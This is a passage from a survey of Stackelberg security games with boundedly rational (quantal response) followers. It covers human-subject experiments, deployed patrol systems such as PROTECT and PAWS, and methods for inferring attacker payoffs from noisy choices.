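Černý, Lisý and colleagues, in *Computing Quantal Stackelberg Equilibrium in Extensive-Form Games*, extend the problem to games with several moves. As in McKelvey and Palfrey's agent model, the follower makes a separate noisy choice at each decision point.

One of their examples shows how noise changes the value of a threat. The follower can stop at once, which gives the leader 18 and the follower 14, or continue. If the follower continues, the leader either cooperates, which gives the leader 12 and the follower 16, or punishes. After a punishment, the follower moves once more and almost always picks the outcome that gives the leader −8 and the follower 11. If the leader is certain to punish, a rational follower expects 11 from continuing, so it stops. It also stops at any probability of punishment above 40%.

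| Leader's commitment | Rational follower | λ = 0.83 | λ = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always punish | 18 | 16.0 | 11.0 |
| Punish just over 40% of the time | 18 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Always cooperate | 12 | 13.0 | 14.0 |

The leader loses nothing by committing to punish if the threat always works. But a softmax follower sometimes continues by mistake, and the leader then has to carry out the threat and lose 8. If punishment is certain, the follower makes this mistake 8% of the time at λ = 0.83 and 27% of the time at λ = 0.33. The best commitment is therefore to always punish at λ = 0.83 and to always cooperate at λ = 0.33. In one-shot decoy games, assuming the wrong λ did the defender little harm. Here the leader loses 3 points whether the assumed λ is too high or too low.

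Unlike a player in the agent model, the follower in this example does not expect to make mistakes later, which can change the leader's best strategy. In another of the paper's examples, the leader should choose one action 71% of the time if the follower ignores future mistakes, and every time if the follower allows for them.

Finding the best commitment in staged games is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for it would also solve thousands of other problems for which none is known. Milec and colleagues prove this even for zero-sum games with a logit follower, using the problem of dividing a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. The leader assigns each number to one of two piles, and the follower then picks a pile, whose total goes to the leader. The follower tends to pick the smaller pile, so the leader does best if the piles are exactly equal. The leader could make the expected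 totals equal without finding such a division by assigning every number at random with equal odds. To prevent this, the proof ties each assignment to a side game that rewards the leader for favouring one action over the other. A method that always found the best commitment would therefore also reveal whether an equal division exists.

Černý and colleagues adapt the binary search and the approximation by straight-line pieces to staged games anyway. Their algorithm must consider every complete plan of the follower, and the number of plans grows exponentially with the follower's decision points. In pursuit games on small networks, it finished within 3.5 hours on cases that a general-purpose optimiser could not solve in three days. On the smallest cases, the optimiser sometimes found better plans, by as much as 21% of the payoff range, because the algorithm's approximation used only three pieces.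 On somewhat larger cases, the algorithm usually found better plans, by up to 18%.

Mai, Bose and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Stackelberg Network Interdiction against a Boundedly Rational Adversary*, study an attacker who chooses a path through a network by a dynamic form of the logit rule. The defender's payoff contains sums over exponentially many paths. Calculating ln Z junction by junction can handle these sums for a fixed defence, but finding the best defence is again a non-convex problem.

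For much larger games, Milec and colleagues settle for a strategy that may not be optimal. They modify counterfactual regret minimisation, a method used for poker, so that in each round the opponent gives a logit response with probability p and a best response otherwise, and they tune p to raise the leader's payoff. They tested this method, which they call restricted quantal response, on a version of Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for points, with almost 100 million possible sequences of play. The table shows how much more than the equilibrium payoff each strategy earns against a softmax opponent, and how much less it could earn against a perfect one.

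| Strategy | Gain against softmax opponent | Possible loss to perfect opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate Nash equilibrium | 1.19 | 0.12 |
| Quantal Nash equilibrium | 2.36 | 4.05 |
| Restricted quantal response | 2.41 | 3.85 |

Restricted quantal response gains more than the QNE strategy against an opponent who follows the logit rule, and its possible loss to a perfect opponent is smaller. Compared with the Nash strategy, it doubles the gain against the logit opponent, but its possible loss to a perfect opponent is about 30 times as large.

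## Human attackers and deployed systems: experiments in security games from 2011

A plan designed for a softmax attacker is useful only if real attackers behave roughly as the model predicts. Security agencies have very little data on real attackers, so Milind Tambe's research group at the University of Southern California paid volunteers to play the attacker. Between 2011 and 2013, the group's experiments first supported quantal response, then gave evidence against it, and then supported a modified version.

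### Eight gates and three guards

In the group's online game, three guards protect eight gates with treasure behind them. The gates represent the eight terminals of Los Angeles International Airport. The player opens one gate. For each gate, the screen shows the player's reward and penalty, the chance that a guard is there, and what the defender gains or loses. In the published example, one gate has a reward of 8, a penalty of −3 and a guard 59% of the time, so opening it is worth 0.41 × 8 − 0.59 × 3, or 1.51 points on average.

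The researchers needed a value of λ before they could compute a plan. *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) describes how they estimated it from the players' choices reported in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010). They used the λ that made those choices most likely. At this λ, the logit rule predicts the same average expected payoff as the players' actual choices gave them. The estimate was 0.76, which means that a gate worth one point more than another attracts 2.1 times as many players. New data from 80 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, later gave 0.55, or 1.7 times as many.

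The experiments compared the quantal response plan with four main alternatives. The standard plan assumes a perfectly rational attacker. Maximin assumes that the attacker will hit whichever gate is worst for the defender. COBRA, from the 2010 paper, assumes that the attacker may choose any gate whose expected payoff is close enough to the best, and guards against the one that is worst for the defender. The fourth uses prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of risky choice, in which people misjudge probabilities and feel losses about twice as strongly as gains.

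Yang and colleagues published their plans and the players' choices, so a reader can calculate what each plan earned. The table lists these earnings for the first of their seven sets of payoffs (the rewards and penalties for the eight gates).

| Plan | Assumed attacker | Defender's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Opens the best gate and breaks ties in the defender's favour | −1.59 |
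| Prospect theory | Misjudges probabilities and dislikes losses | −0.76 |
| Maximin | Opens the gate that is worst for the defender | −0.55 |
| COBRA | Opens any gate within 2.5 points of the best | −0.38 |
| Quantal response, λ = 0.76 | Follows the logit rule | 0.21 |

The perfect-rationality plan should have earned the defender 2.67 points, assuming the attacker opened gate 6, the best one for the defender. But the plan made all eight gates almost equally good for the attacker, at 1.60 to 1.71 points each, and only 23% of players opened gate 6. Another 36% opened gate 8, where there was a guard just 7% of the time and the defender lost about 4 points on average. The quantal response plan raised the chance of a guard at gate 8 to 18%, and only 6% of players opened it. It also left gate 4 fairly exposed, because the defender lost only one point from a successful attack there, and 30% of players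 opened that gate.

The results for the other payoff tables were similar but less clear-cut. Between 80 and 91 people played each game. At the 10% significance level, the quantal response plan with λ = 0.76 beat maximin and the prospect theory plan with standard parameters in all seven payoff tables, perfect rationality in six, COBRA in five, and a more cautious version of the prospect theory plan in only four. *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard* (An, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2013) reports a smaller trial with 40 players. In that trial, quantal response averaged higher than COBRA in all seven payoff tables, but the difference was clearly significant in only three.

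COBRA's weakness was its sharp cutoff, which ruled out attacks on any gate whose payoff to the attacker wasn't close enough to the best. In one payoff table, a gate with a reward of only 1 point and a penalty of −10 fell outside the cutoff, so COBRA left it completely unguarded. But 14% of players attacked it for the certain point, and the defender lost 6 points each time. The logit rule gives every gate some probability of attack, so a plan based on it is less likely to leave a gate unguarded when the defender has a lot to lose there.

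Quantal response, which depends only on expected payoff, has trouble explaining Gate 8's popularity under the perfect-rationality plan. The eight gates had nearly equal expected payoffs, so the logit rule at λ = 0.76 predicts that 12% or 13% of players will open each one. Yang and colleagues added a bonus for the least guarded gate to the model. With the fitted bonus, players are about 2.2 times as likely to open that gate as another with the same expected payoff. On four more payoff tables, chosen because the two kinds of plan differed, the modified model did significantly better in two and about equally well in the other two.

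### MATCH beats quantal response

In 2012, Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, proposed a method that doesn't try to predict the attacker's mistakes. Their method, MATCH, starts from the attacker's best gate and requires that, for every other gate,

defender's loss from the deviation ≤ β × attacker's loss from the deviation.

Among the plans that satisfy this condition, MATCH picks the one that earns the defender the most when the attacker opens the gate that is best for the attacker. With β = 0 it gives the defender the same worst-case guarantee as maximin, and with a very large β it becomes the perfect-rationality plan. Pita and colleagues used β = 1 throughout. That value rules out the perfect-rationality plan in the table above, under which opening gate 8 instead of gate 6 lowered the attacker's score by 0.04 points and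 the defender's by 6.69.

Researchers compared MATCH with the quantal response method on 100 new payoff tables and the four central ones from the earlier study. 363 people played 8,823 games.

| Payoff tables | MATCH significantly better | Undecided | Quantal response significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 new | 42 | 52 | 6 |
| 4 from the earlier study | 2 | 2 | 0 |

With 100 comparisons at the 5% level, chance alone would produce a few wins on each side, so 6 wins are weak evidence of a difference, while 42 are strong evidence. Pita and colleagues also tested whether the players' choices were consistent with the logit probabilities, and rejected the model in 83 of the 100 new payoff tables.

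A badly chosen λ might have explained this, so the researchers took 15 of the payoff tables where MATCH had won, fitted λ separately for each, and repeated the comparison with 41 new players. The fitted values ranged from 0.01 to 1.39. MATCH still won on 8 of the 15 tables, the other 7 were undecided, and the test rejected the logit probabilities on all 15. The choice of λ was therefore not the whole problem on these tables. Because the researchers chose only tables where quantal response had already lost, the results don't show how well it would do in general with a refitted λ.

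This result was surprising because quantal response had decades of support, and the method that beat it used no tuning and no theory of human error.

### SUQR

Some of the same researchers answered in 2013. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the softmax rule but replaced expected payoff with a weighted sum of the numbers on the screen. In their model, subjective utility quantal response (SUQR), the probability that the attacker chooses target t is

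q(t) = exp(w₁x(t) + w₂R(t) + w₃P(t)) / Z,

where x(t) is the chance of a guard, R(t) is the attacker's reward, P(t) is the penalty (a negative number), and Z is the partition function. There is no separate λ, because multiplying all the weights by a constant has the same effect.

Nguyen and colleagues fitted the weights to the choices of 33 people in ten games and got −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15. With these weights, raising the chance of a guard at a gate by 10 percentage points lowers the odds that an attacker chooses it over any other gate by 63%, the same effect as lowering its reward by 2.7 points.

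SUQR adds the guard probability to the reward, whereas expected payoff multiplies them. The two rules differ most in how much guards matter at different gates. Under plain quantal response with λ = 0.76, an extra 10 percentage points of guarding lowers the odds of an attack by 78% at a gate with a reward of 10 and a penalty of −10, but by only 14% at a gate with a reward of 1 and a penalty of −1. Under SUQR, it lowers them by 63% at both. People who look at the guard percentage first and don't multiply it by the reward or penalty would behave more as SUQR predicts.

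Nguyen and colleagues then compared the models on 100 payoff tables from the MATCH experiments. SUQR's predictions were consistent with the choices in 51% of the tables, compared with 8% for plain quantal response. A five-weight version that added the defender's reward and penalty was consistent in 44%, so the extra information didn't help. Pita and colleagues had found plain quantal response consistent with the data in 17 of their 100 tables, rather than 8, but that is still far below 51%.

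Still, the test rejected SUQR in about half of the payoff tables. For the perfect-rationality plan discussed above, SUQR predicts that 46% of players will open gate 8, which is much closer to the actual 36% than plain quantal response's prediction. But because gate 6 had a guard 59% of the time, SUQR predicts that only 2% of players will open it, and 23% did.

#### The rematch

The new planning method, SU-BRQR, computes the defender's best plan against a SUQR attacker. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with MATCH on 22 payoff tables, with at least 45 players for each game. SU-BRQR won on 13, MATCH won on 1, and the other 8 had no clear winner. Across all of the paper's experiments, 547 people played 11,102 games.

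They also built improved versions of MATCH, which help separate the effect of the new utility function from that of the softmax rule. The table shows the number of significant wins out of 22.

| Comparison | Wins for the first | Wins for the second |
|---|---|---|
| MATCH with SUQR's weighted sum, against original MATCH | 11 | 3 |
| SU-BRQR, against MATCH with the weighted sum | 8 | 2 |
| SU-BRQR, against MATCH with the weighted sum and a tuned β | 5 | 3 |

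The first row shows that the weighted sum helps even a method with no softmax rule. In the second row, both methods use the same weighted sum, and the one with softmax noise does better. Together, these results support the softmax noise but not the assumption that people respond to expected payoff. The last row shows that the evidence for the noise is weaker than the headline result suggests. However, the researchers chose β by simulating SUQR attackers, so this version of MATCH also relied on the softmax model.

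#### Intelligence experts and bigger games

Because Mechanical Turk workers differ greatly from trained attackers, Nguyen and colleagues had 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit play the same 22 payoff tables. The experts were only slightly more precise, with a fitted λ for plain quantal response of 0.91, compared with 0.77 for the online workers. At these values, if one gate was worth one point more than another, an expert was 2.5 times as likely to choose it, and an online worker 2.2 times as likely.

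SU-BRQR, still using weights from online workers, earned more than the perfect-rationality plan in all 22 payoff tables, and significantly more in 19. It earned significantly more than MATCH in 6 tables and significantly less in 3, with no significant difference in the other 13. Its average was higher than MATCH's in half of the tables, so the two methods performed about equally against experts. Refitting the weights to the experts' choices gave −11.0, 0.54 and 0.35, but the researchers had too little access to the experts to test a plan based on these weights.

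In a larger game with 24 gates and 9 guards, SU-BRQR beat MATCH 8 to 3 with the old weights. With new weights of −15.29, 0.53 and 0.34, fitted to 388 choices in the larger game, it won 11 to 1. SUQR's weights, like λ, therefore don't transfer perfectly between games, but refitting them to a modest amount of data from the new game can make up for this.

### Attackers who remember

In the gates experiments, each choice was more or less a fresh start, but poachers and illegal fishers come back knowing whether they were caught last time. Kar, Fang and colleagues studied such repeated attacks in *A Game of Thrones* (2015), using a game about poaching. Players chose one of 25 cells in a park to place a snare, while nine rangers protected nine of the cells. The same people played five rounds over several weeks, and an average of 38 people finished all five for each model and animal layout.

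Players chose a cell with similar features in the next round 75% of the time after a success and 52% of the time after a failure. Some of this gap may come from the cells, since players who pick lightly guarded cells succeed more often and have good reason to keep picking them. But whether an attack succeeded probably still matters, and a model that records only where people attacked leaves it out.

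The first attempt to fit SUQR also went wrong. Its weight on ranger coverage came out positive, at 2.876 for one layout, as if rangers attracted poachers. Kar and colleagues prove that the best plan against such an attacker has no randomness, so some cells would never have a ranger and poachers could learn to use them safely. They explain the positive weight by saying that people don't perceive probabilities linearly. Players avoided heavily guarded cells but hardly distinguished between low and moderate coverage. Another possible reason is that the first-round plan, maximin, puts more rangers where there are more animals, which makes their effects hard to separate. The same fit gave reward a negative weight, which is some evidence for this.

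They replaced the coverage probability p with

f(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ),

where the data determine δ and γ. The fitted curves were S-shaped, meaning that people treated low probabilities as lower than they were and high ones as higher. Prospect theory has the opposite shape. With the curve in place, the weight on coverage became negative, as it should be.

The full model, SHARP, also uses the players' past results. It gives each cell type an attractiveness score A between −1 and 1. The score is successes minus failures, divided by the total number of attacks and averaged over the rounds so far. SHARP multiplies the weights on animal density and the penalty by 1 + dA, and the weights on coverage and distance by 1 − dA, so after a run of successes animal density counts for more and coverage for less. The factor d starts at one quarter and rises over the rounds, which gives early results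 less influence. In the paper's example, the utility of a cell where every attack had succeeded rises from −0.29 to 0.855, which roughly triples its weight in the softmax rule. For cell types that nobody has yet faced, SHARP uses scores from the five most similar types.

The defender first switched from maximin to a fitted model in the second round. In that round, on one layout, maximin earned the defender −0.18 per attack and SHARP earned −0.10, but SUQR with the curved probabilities earned −5.26. One round of data had covered too few combinations of animals and rangers, and the model extrapolated badly. SUQR beat maximin in later rounds, but on the other layout tested, its total took all five rounds to catch up with maximin's. In a park where rounds last months, many animals could die before the model catches up.

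SHARP did significantly better than all the other fitted models in every round after the first. When Kar and colleagues turned off its discounting of early data by setting d to 1, the model still beat SUQR but did worse than full SHARP, so the discounting and the tracking of successes and failures both seem to have helped. The experiment can't show how much each contributed.

#### Ten models of opportunistic crime

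Thieves who wander through a city and steal when they see an opportunity are another kind of follower. In *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games*, Dehghani Abbasi, Short and colleagues asked 167 people to collect stars at six metro stations while two officers patrolled. Players knew how much time the officers spent at each station on average, but could see an officer only on arrival. If they met one, they missed the stars they would have collected but faced no other penalty.

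The researchers set out to compare ten models, but one was identical to another once fitted, which left nine. They fitted each model to 70% of the data and measured its error on the rest. The table gives the main results.

| Model | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | 0.196 |
| Logit quantal response | 0.187 |
| Power version of quantal response | 0.180 |
| SUQR | 0.175 |
| SUQR with separate weights for when an officer is in view | 0.170 |
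| The same, with curved probabilities | 0.164 |
| The same, with gains and losses measured from the current station | 0.164 |

The ranking agrees with the gates experiments, but the gaps are small. The best model's error is 12% below that of plain quantal response. The basic version of SUQR beat plain quantal response only at the 10% significance level, and the differences among the SUQR models in the table could easily be due to chance. The fitted probability curve was again S-shaped, mapping a 5% chance of meeting an officer to about 3% and a 25% chance to about 37%. Two experiments with different games found the opposite of prospect theory's usual pattern, which is decent evidence that patrol designers shouldn't simply borrow that theory's standard curve.

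### PROTECT in the Port of Boston

In April 2011, before this dispute was settled, the US Coast Guard began planning patrols in the Port of Boston with PROTECT. An and colleagues believe PROTECT was the first real-world security system to use a quantal response model.

PROTECT groups nearby targets into patrol areas and lists every route that starts and ends at the base within the time limit. A crew can check each area quickly or more thoroughly. The number of routes would quickly become unmanageable, so the software merges routes that protect the same areas equally well and drops any route that another one improves on. It then finds the best mixture of routes with PASAQ, the piecewise method from 2012, and draws a schedule at random. Risk analysts supplied the value of each target, including possible deaths and economic damage. For simplicity, the first version assumed that the Coast Guard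 lost whatever the attacker gained.

There were no attacks from which to estimate λ. An and colleagues found that, with Boston's payoffs, an attacker with λ = 4 nearly always chose the same target, while one with λ = 0.5 chose almost at random. Coast Guard experts on terrorist behaviour suggested allowing for a broad range, so the team used 0.5 to 4. They then chose λ = 1.5 because the plan computed with it did best on average against attackers in that range. This is a sensible way to choose λ without data, but it doesn't estimate how terrorists behave.

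In simulations, the plan for λ = 1.5 beat the perfect-rationality plan over the whole range. It was also less affected by patrol crews' mistakes. The perfect-rationality plan leaves many targets tied as the worst for the Coast Guard, so a missed patrol anywhere makes one of them the new weak point. The quantal response plan usually has only one worst target, so a random mistake is less likely to affect it. However, the simulated attackers follow the model, so these results can't show that real attackers behave the same way.

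The Coast Guard collected some evidence from the port. Before PROTECT, patrols followed a weekly pattern, with very few on one day and a peak on another, and crews didn't consistently visit the more valuable targets more often. Afterwards, there was no quiet day, and the valuable areas got steady attention all week. A team of mock attackers, who assessed the port from a terrorist's point of view, judged that deterrence had improved. Crews also reported some illicit activity in the port, while no such reports were documented before PROTECT. The crews had received better guidance on how to patrol at the same time, so the improvements can't all be attributed to PROTECT.

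Nobody could measure whether PROTECT prevented an attack, because attacks on ports are so rare that even a very good patrol plan would have no visible effect on the statistics. The evaluation also didn't compare PROTECT with a simpler randomised schedule that gave more weight to valuable targets, which would also have removed the weekly pattern. The port data are good evidence that the software improved on the old schedules, but they provide almost no evidence about whether the softmax model was the reason.

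Some practical difficulties, such as explaining randomness to users, had little to do with game theory. One user complained that PROTECT had never started a patrol at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. in 60 days, and asked whether the program was broken. With one patrol a day and 24 equally likely starting hours, each hour has about an 8% chance of never coming up in 60 days, so about two hours would be missing on average. The researchers eventually prepared a briefing on randomness.

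An and Tambe (2012) wrote that the port of New York was already using PROTECT. The longer account from 2013 describes its use in New York as a test that might be extended to other ports.

### Wildlife patrols

Poaching gives researchers a steady supply of attacks to study, which port security can't. PAWS, a system for planning ranger patrols, originally used a Bayesian version of SUQR that lets weights differ between poachers. Rangers tested PAWS in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park in April 2014. A year later, the Bayesian version of SUQR did worst of all the models in Kar and colleagues' poaching game, on both layouts where they tried it. They had already given it nonlinear probability weighting, so its poor performance wasn't due to lacking that feature.

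Real patrol records are also much less complete than laboratory data. An experimenter knows every cell that a player attacked, but rangers know only about the snares they find. A missing record may mean that there were no poachers or that nobody patrolled the area.

In 2017 a team that included Kar, Fang and Tambe compared 41 models on the park's poaching records. A group of decision trees, which sort places by a series of yes-or-no questions about their features, predicted poaching better than models in the quantal response family. Rangers then used the trees' predictions for a month and found a poached elephant and more than a dozen snares that poachers hadn't yet set. The trial had no comparison area, so it is unclear how much ordinary patrols would have found.

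In that park, a simpler predictor forecast where poachers would strike next better than the softmax models did. Planning patrols is harder because the trees learn from existing places and patrols, and if rangers change their routes a lot, poachers may move in ways that the old records don't show. A defender still needs some model of how attackers respond to a new plan, and SUQR at least includes the chance of meeting a ranger as an input.

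## Inferring what the follower wants from noisy choices, 2009 onwards

A defender usually has some idea of what an attacker would gain from each target. Other leaders know much less. A shop, for example, can see what its customers buy at each price but not what the goods are worth to them, so it has to infer their payoffs from their choices. This is called inverse game theory. The follower's mistakes usually help a great deal with the inference, because how often the follower makes a mistake shows how much it loses by making it.

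### What a perfectly rational follower reveals

In the 9-and-1 game, a perfectly rational follower plays Left if the leader's probability of Up is below 0.5 and Right if it is above. A leader who doesn't know the follower's payoffs can find this threshold to within 0.001 by binary search, using ten queries (commitments tried out on the follower). The leader can learn nothing else, since a follower with payoffs 100 times larger would make the same choices.

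The search gets much harder with more actions. *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, 2009) divides the space of leader strategies into regions according to the follower's best response. In one example, the leader has three actions, and the follower earns 1 for matching the leader's action and nothing otherwise. The leader's mixed strategies form a triangle, which splits into three equal regions according to the action the leader plays most. A leader who knows all the boundaries can find the best commitment by solving the usual linear programs.

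Their algorithm first tries random commitments until it has found a point in every region. It then picks a commitment that could still belong to two regions, observes the response, and searches along a line towards a point with a different response. This leads to an undiscovered boundary, and a few more searches nearby fix its position. With d leader actions, k follower actions and L bits of precision, the number of queries is of the order of

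(1/ε) k ln k + dk²L,

where ε is the smallest region's share of the space. The first term is the problem. Suppose one region has the same shape as the whole space but is a tenth as wide. It takes up 10% of the space when the leader has two actions, but only a billionth when the leader has ten. Random search would then need about a billion queries to find it, and the best commitment may lie there.

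*Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* (Peng, Shen and colleagues, 2019) improved on this with a method that checks the corners of the regions. *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues, 2024) explains that the number of queries no longer grows exponentially with L, but still grows exponentially with the number of leader or follower actions unless one of those numbers stays fixed. Peng and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth. By the standard bound, a region can have up to 184,756 corners when both players have ten actions, and up to 138 billion when both have twenty.

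The 2019 method also assumes that an indifferent follower breaks ties in whatever way the algorithm needs. Bacchiocchi and colleagues removed this assumption and several others. They found a game in which the 2019 method fails even though all its assumptions hold, and another in which its binary search takes exponentially many steps because a randomly drawn commitment has too many digits. Their algorithm limits the number of digits, but the exponential dependence on the number of actions remains.

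All these methods need so many queries because a best response shows only which action the follower prefers, not by how much or how the other actions compare. The results also assume that the follower answers honestly. Letchford and colleagues imagine a new follower in every round, since a returning one could mislead the leader. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) examines that possibility.

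### Reading payoffs from log-odds

A softmax follower chooses every action some of the time, and the log-odds identity turns the frequencies into payoff differences. Let x be the leader's mixed strategy and V_j the list of the follower's payoffs from action j, one for each leader action. The follower's expected payoff from j is x·V_j, the average of that list weighted by x. The identity becomes

ln(P_j / P_k) = λ x·(V_j − V_k).

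In the 9-and-1 game at λ = 1, a follower who knows that the leader always plays Up chooses Right 73.1% of the time. The log-odds are ln(0.731/0.269) = 1, so the payoff from Right is 1 higher than the payoff from Left. If the leader always plays Down, the follower chooses Right 26.9% of the time, so the payoff from Right is 1 lower. Expected payoffs are linear in the leader's probabilities, so when the leader plays Up with probability p, the advantage of Right is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. The leader can therefore calculate the threshold of 0.5 without searching for it, and can also calculate how strongly the follower prefers one action on either side of it.

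In practice the leader sees individual choices and has to estimate the frequencies from them. If the follower chooses the worse of two actions with probability q, the standard error of the estimated payoff difference after N observations is about 1/(λ√(Nq(1 − q))). The table shows how many observations reduce this error to 0.1 when the true difference is 1 and the leader knows λ.

| λ | Follower picks the worse action | Observations needed |
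|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 40,100 |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 1,700 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 510 |
| 2.4 | 8.3% | 230 |
| 5 | 0.67% | 600 |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 22,000 |

A leader learns little about what a follower wants if the follower chooses almost at random, because the payoffs hardly affect the choices, or if the follower is very precise, because it so rarely makes a mistake. The leader learns most from a follower who makes a mistake about one time in twelve.

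### Three strategies in a security game

*Three Strategies to Success* (Haghtalab, Fang and colleagues, 2016) uses log-odds to show that a defender can learn an attacker's payoffs from the responses to only three patrol plans. It assumes that the attacker's payoff from target t is w_t p_t + c_t, where p_t is the chance that a guard covers the target. The constants w_t and c_t differ between targets and absorb λ.

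Counting equations shows why three plans are needed. With n targets there are n slopes and n constants, but adding the same amount to every constant leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so one constant can be set to zero. This leaves 2n − 1 unknowns. Each plan gives n − 1 equations, one for each independent log-odds. Two plans give 2n − 2 equations, which is one too few, and three give 3n − 3, which is enough.

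Suppose there are two warehouses, with c₂ = 0, and the defender records these attacks.

| Guard at first | Guard at second | Attacks on first | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 81.8% | 1.5 |
| 70% | 30% | 62.2% | 0.5 |
| 50% | 20% | 71.1% | 0.9 |

The first and third plans differ only in how often the second warehouse is guarded. Cutting this by 0.3 lowers the log-odds by 0.6, so w₂ = −2. Going from the first plan to the second moves a guard from the second warehouse to the first for 20% of the time and lowers the log-odds by 1. The second warehouse accounts for 0.4 of this drop, leaving 0.6 for the first, so w₁ = −3. Putting these values into the first row gives c₁ = 2.

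The third plan leaves a guard idle 30% of the time. If the guard always stood at one warehouse or the other, extra coverage at the first would always mean equally less at the second, and the defender could not separate the two effects. The theorem deals with this by requiring the plans to differ enough. If we plot each plan as a point, with the coverage of target t on one axis and that of target n on the other, the three points must not lie on a line. Let κ be twice the area of the smallest such triangle, and let ν be the smallest difference in coverage between two plans at any target. (The example has ν = 0, which the algebra tolerates but the theorem, which has to allow for sampling error, does not.) To learn every payoff to within ε with probability 1 − δ, the defender needs a number of attacks per plan of the order of

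ln(n/δ) / (ρ(ενκ)²),

where ρ is the lowest probability with which the attacker chooses any target.

If ε is at most 1/4 and the defender's payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the plan computed from the learned payoffs is at most 8ε worse than the best plan. The defender can learn from any three plans that differ enough, so it never has to try a terrible one just to learn from it.

Haghtalab and colleagues tested the method on simulated attackers with 8, 12 and 16 targets. After about 2,000 attacks per plan, the predicted attack probabilities were off by at most 0.02 on average. They consider that number of attacks realistic because rangers in some areas find over a thousand snares a year. But three plans need 6,000 attacks, which would take about six years to collect at that rate, and poachers' preferences would have to stay the same throughout.

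The choice of plans makes a large difference. With 8 targets, picking plans at random instead of making them very different reduced κν from 0.498 to 0.045, which by the formula means about 120 times as many attacks are needed for the same accuracy. Human choices from the earlier gate and poaching experiments showed a similar pattern. In 26 of 30 payoff tables, fitting the model to the three most different of five plans predicted behaviour better than fitting it to the three most similar. This evidence is only suggestive, because the score included the plans used for fitting and each game had only 30 to 50 choices.

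The paper also extends the theorem to payoffs that are any smooth function of coverage, but the sample bound becomes too large to be useful. For a payoff that changes by at most 1 as coverage goes from none to full, the bound for learning it to within 0.1 is more than 10^400 attacks.

### Learning from records

Sinha, Kar and Tambe, in *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, also from 2016, study a defender who can't choose the plans and has to learn from existing records. They ask how many attacks make it likely that the fitted model predicts almost as well as the best model of its type. Let T be the number of targets, α the allowed shortfall in average log-likelihood, and δ the allowed chance of failure. For a form of SUQR, the softmax rule on weighted target features, in which each target has its own constant, the number grows as

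(1/α²) [ln(1/δ) + T ln(T/α)].

In standard SUQR, where all targets share the same few weights, the last term is only ln(T/α). In a very flexible model that only requires the log-odds to change gradually with coverage, it is T^(T+1)/α^T. With 8 targets and α = 0.1, the last term is about 35 in the first case, 4 in standard SUQR and 10^16 in the flexible model.

The formulas omit large constants. If the log-odds can range from −5 to 5, the full bound for the first model is about 500 million attacks at 95% confidence. The 2012 records from Queen Elizabeth National Park contained 655 attacks. The bounds are therefore useful for comparing models, but not for deciding how much data to collect.

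The park data show the expected slow improvement. Sinha and colleagues split the records into training and test sets 100 times and measured the error that only one split exceeded. For standard SUQR, this fell from 2.81 with a quarter of the data to 1.80 with all of it. They estimated that two more years of records would lower it only to 1.64. The flexible model predicted poaching better than SUQR, despite its discouraging bound. Presumably real patrol plans cover only a small part of the possible plans, so the model didn't have to learn how poachers would respond to all of them.

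But good prediction doesn't guarantee a good plan. In the extreme case where a defender has always used one bad plan, the records show exactly how attackers respond to it, so a model can predict new data from that plan very well and still be wrong about every alternative. The plan that looks best under the model may look good only because nobody has tried it. To guarantee a nearly optimal plan, Sinha and colleagues have to assume that the records include plans close to the true optimum and to the one the model recommends. They advise collecting data on attacks against many different plans.

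Haghtalab and colleagues give almost the opposite advice: group old patrol data into a few plans with many attacks each. Which advice is better depends on whether payoffs are linear in coverage. If they are, three plans determine the whole line and the defender can safely extrapolate, but extra attacks against the same three plans would never reveal that payoffs aren't linear. The poaching experiments described earlier found S-shaped responses to coverage, so a sensible defender would want at least a few plans beyond the minimum.

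### Any game with m leader actions

Wu and colleagues extended the result to general games in 2022. If the leader has m actions and the follower has n, the follower's behaviour depends on m(n − 1) payoff differences. Each commitment gives n − 1 log-odds, so m commitments are enough regardless of n, provided that none is a weighted sum of the others.

To recover the payoffs, the leader solves

minimise Σ_t [ln Σ_j exp(z_j(t)) − Σ_j y_j(t) z_j(t)], where z_j(t) = λ x(t)·V_j.

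Here x(t) is the t-th commitment and y_j(t) is the fraction of times the follower responded to it with action j. The first term in the brackets is ln Z. The whole expression is the negative log-likelihood of the observed choices, so minimizing it is maximum likelihood estimation. The problem is convex. Setting the derivative with respect to z_j(t) to zero gives exp(z_j(t))/Z = y_j(t), so the fitted probabilities match the observed fractions. Solving m sets of linear equations then gives the payoffs.

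When the leader sees only single choices, the number of observations needed is of the order of

m ln(mn/δ) / (ρε²).

Again δ is the allowed chance of failure and ρ is the smallest positive probability of any follower action under the commitments used. The relative error in the estimated probabilities is ε, so if ε = 0.1, a true probability of 10% might be estimated as 9% or 11%. Taking logarithms turns this relative error into an absolute error of about ε in the log-odds, and dividing by λ gives an average payoff error of about ε/λ. The factor 1/(ρε²) appears because the probability of the rarest action is the hardest to estimate. If each player has ten actions, ρ = 0.01, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 760,000 observations, and at λ = 8 the average payoff error is about 0.0125.

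A higher λ therefore makes the same error in log-odds correspond to a smaller payoff error, but it also makes bad actions rarer. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, ρ can be as low as exp(−λ)/n. As λ grows, this exponential decline soon outweighs the first effect, as in the table for two actions above.

#### The PURE algorithm

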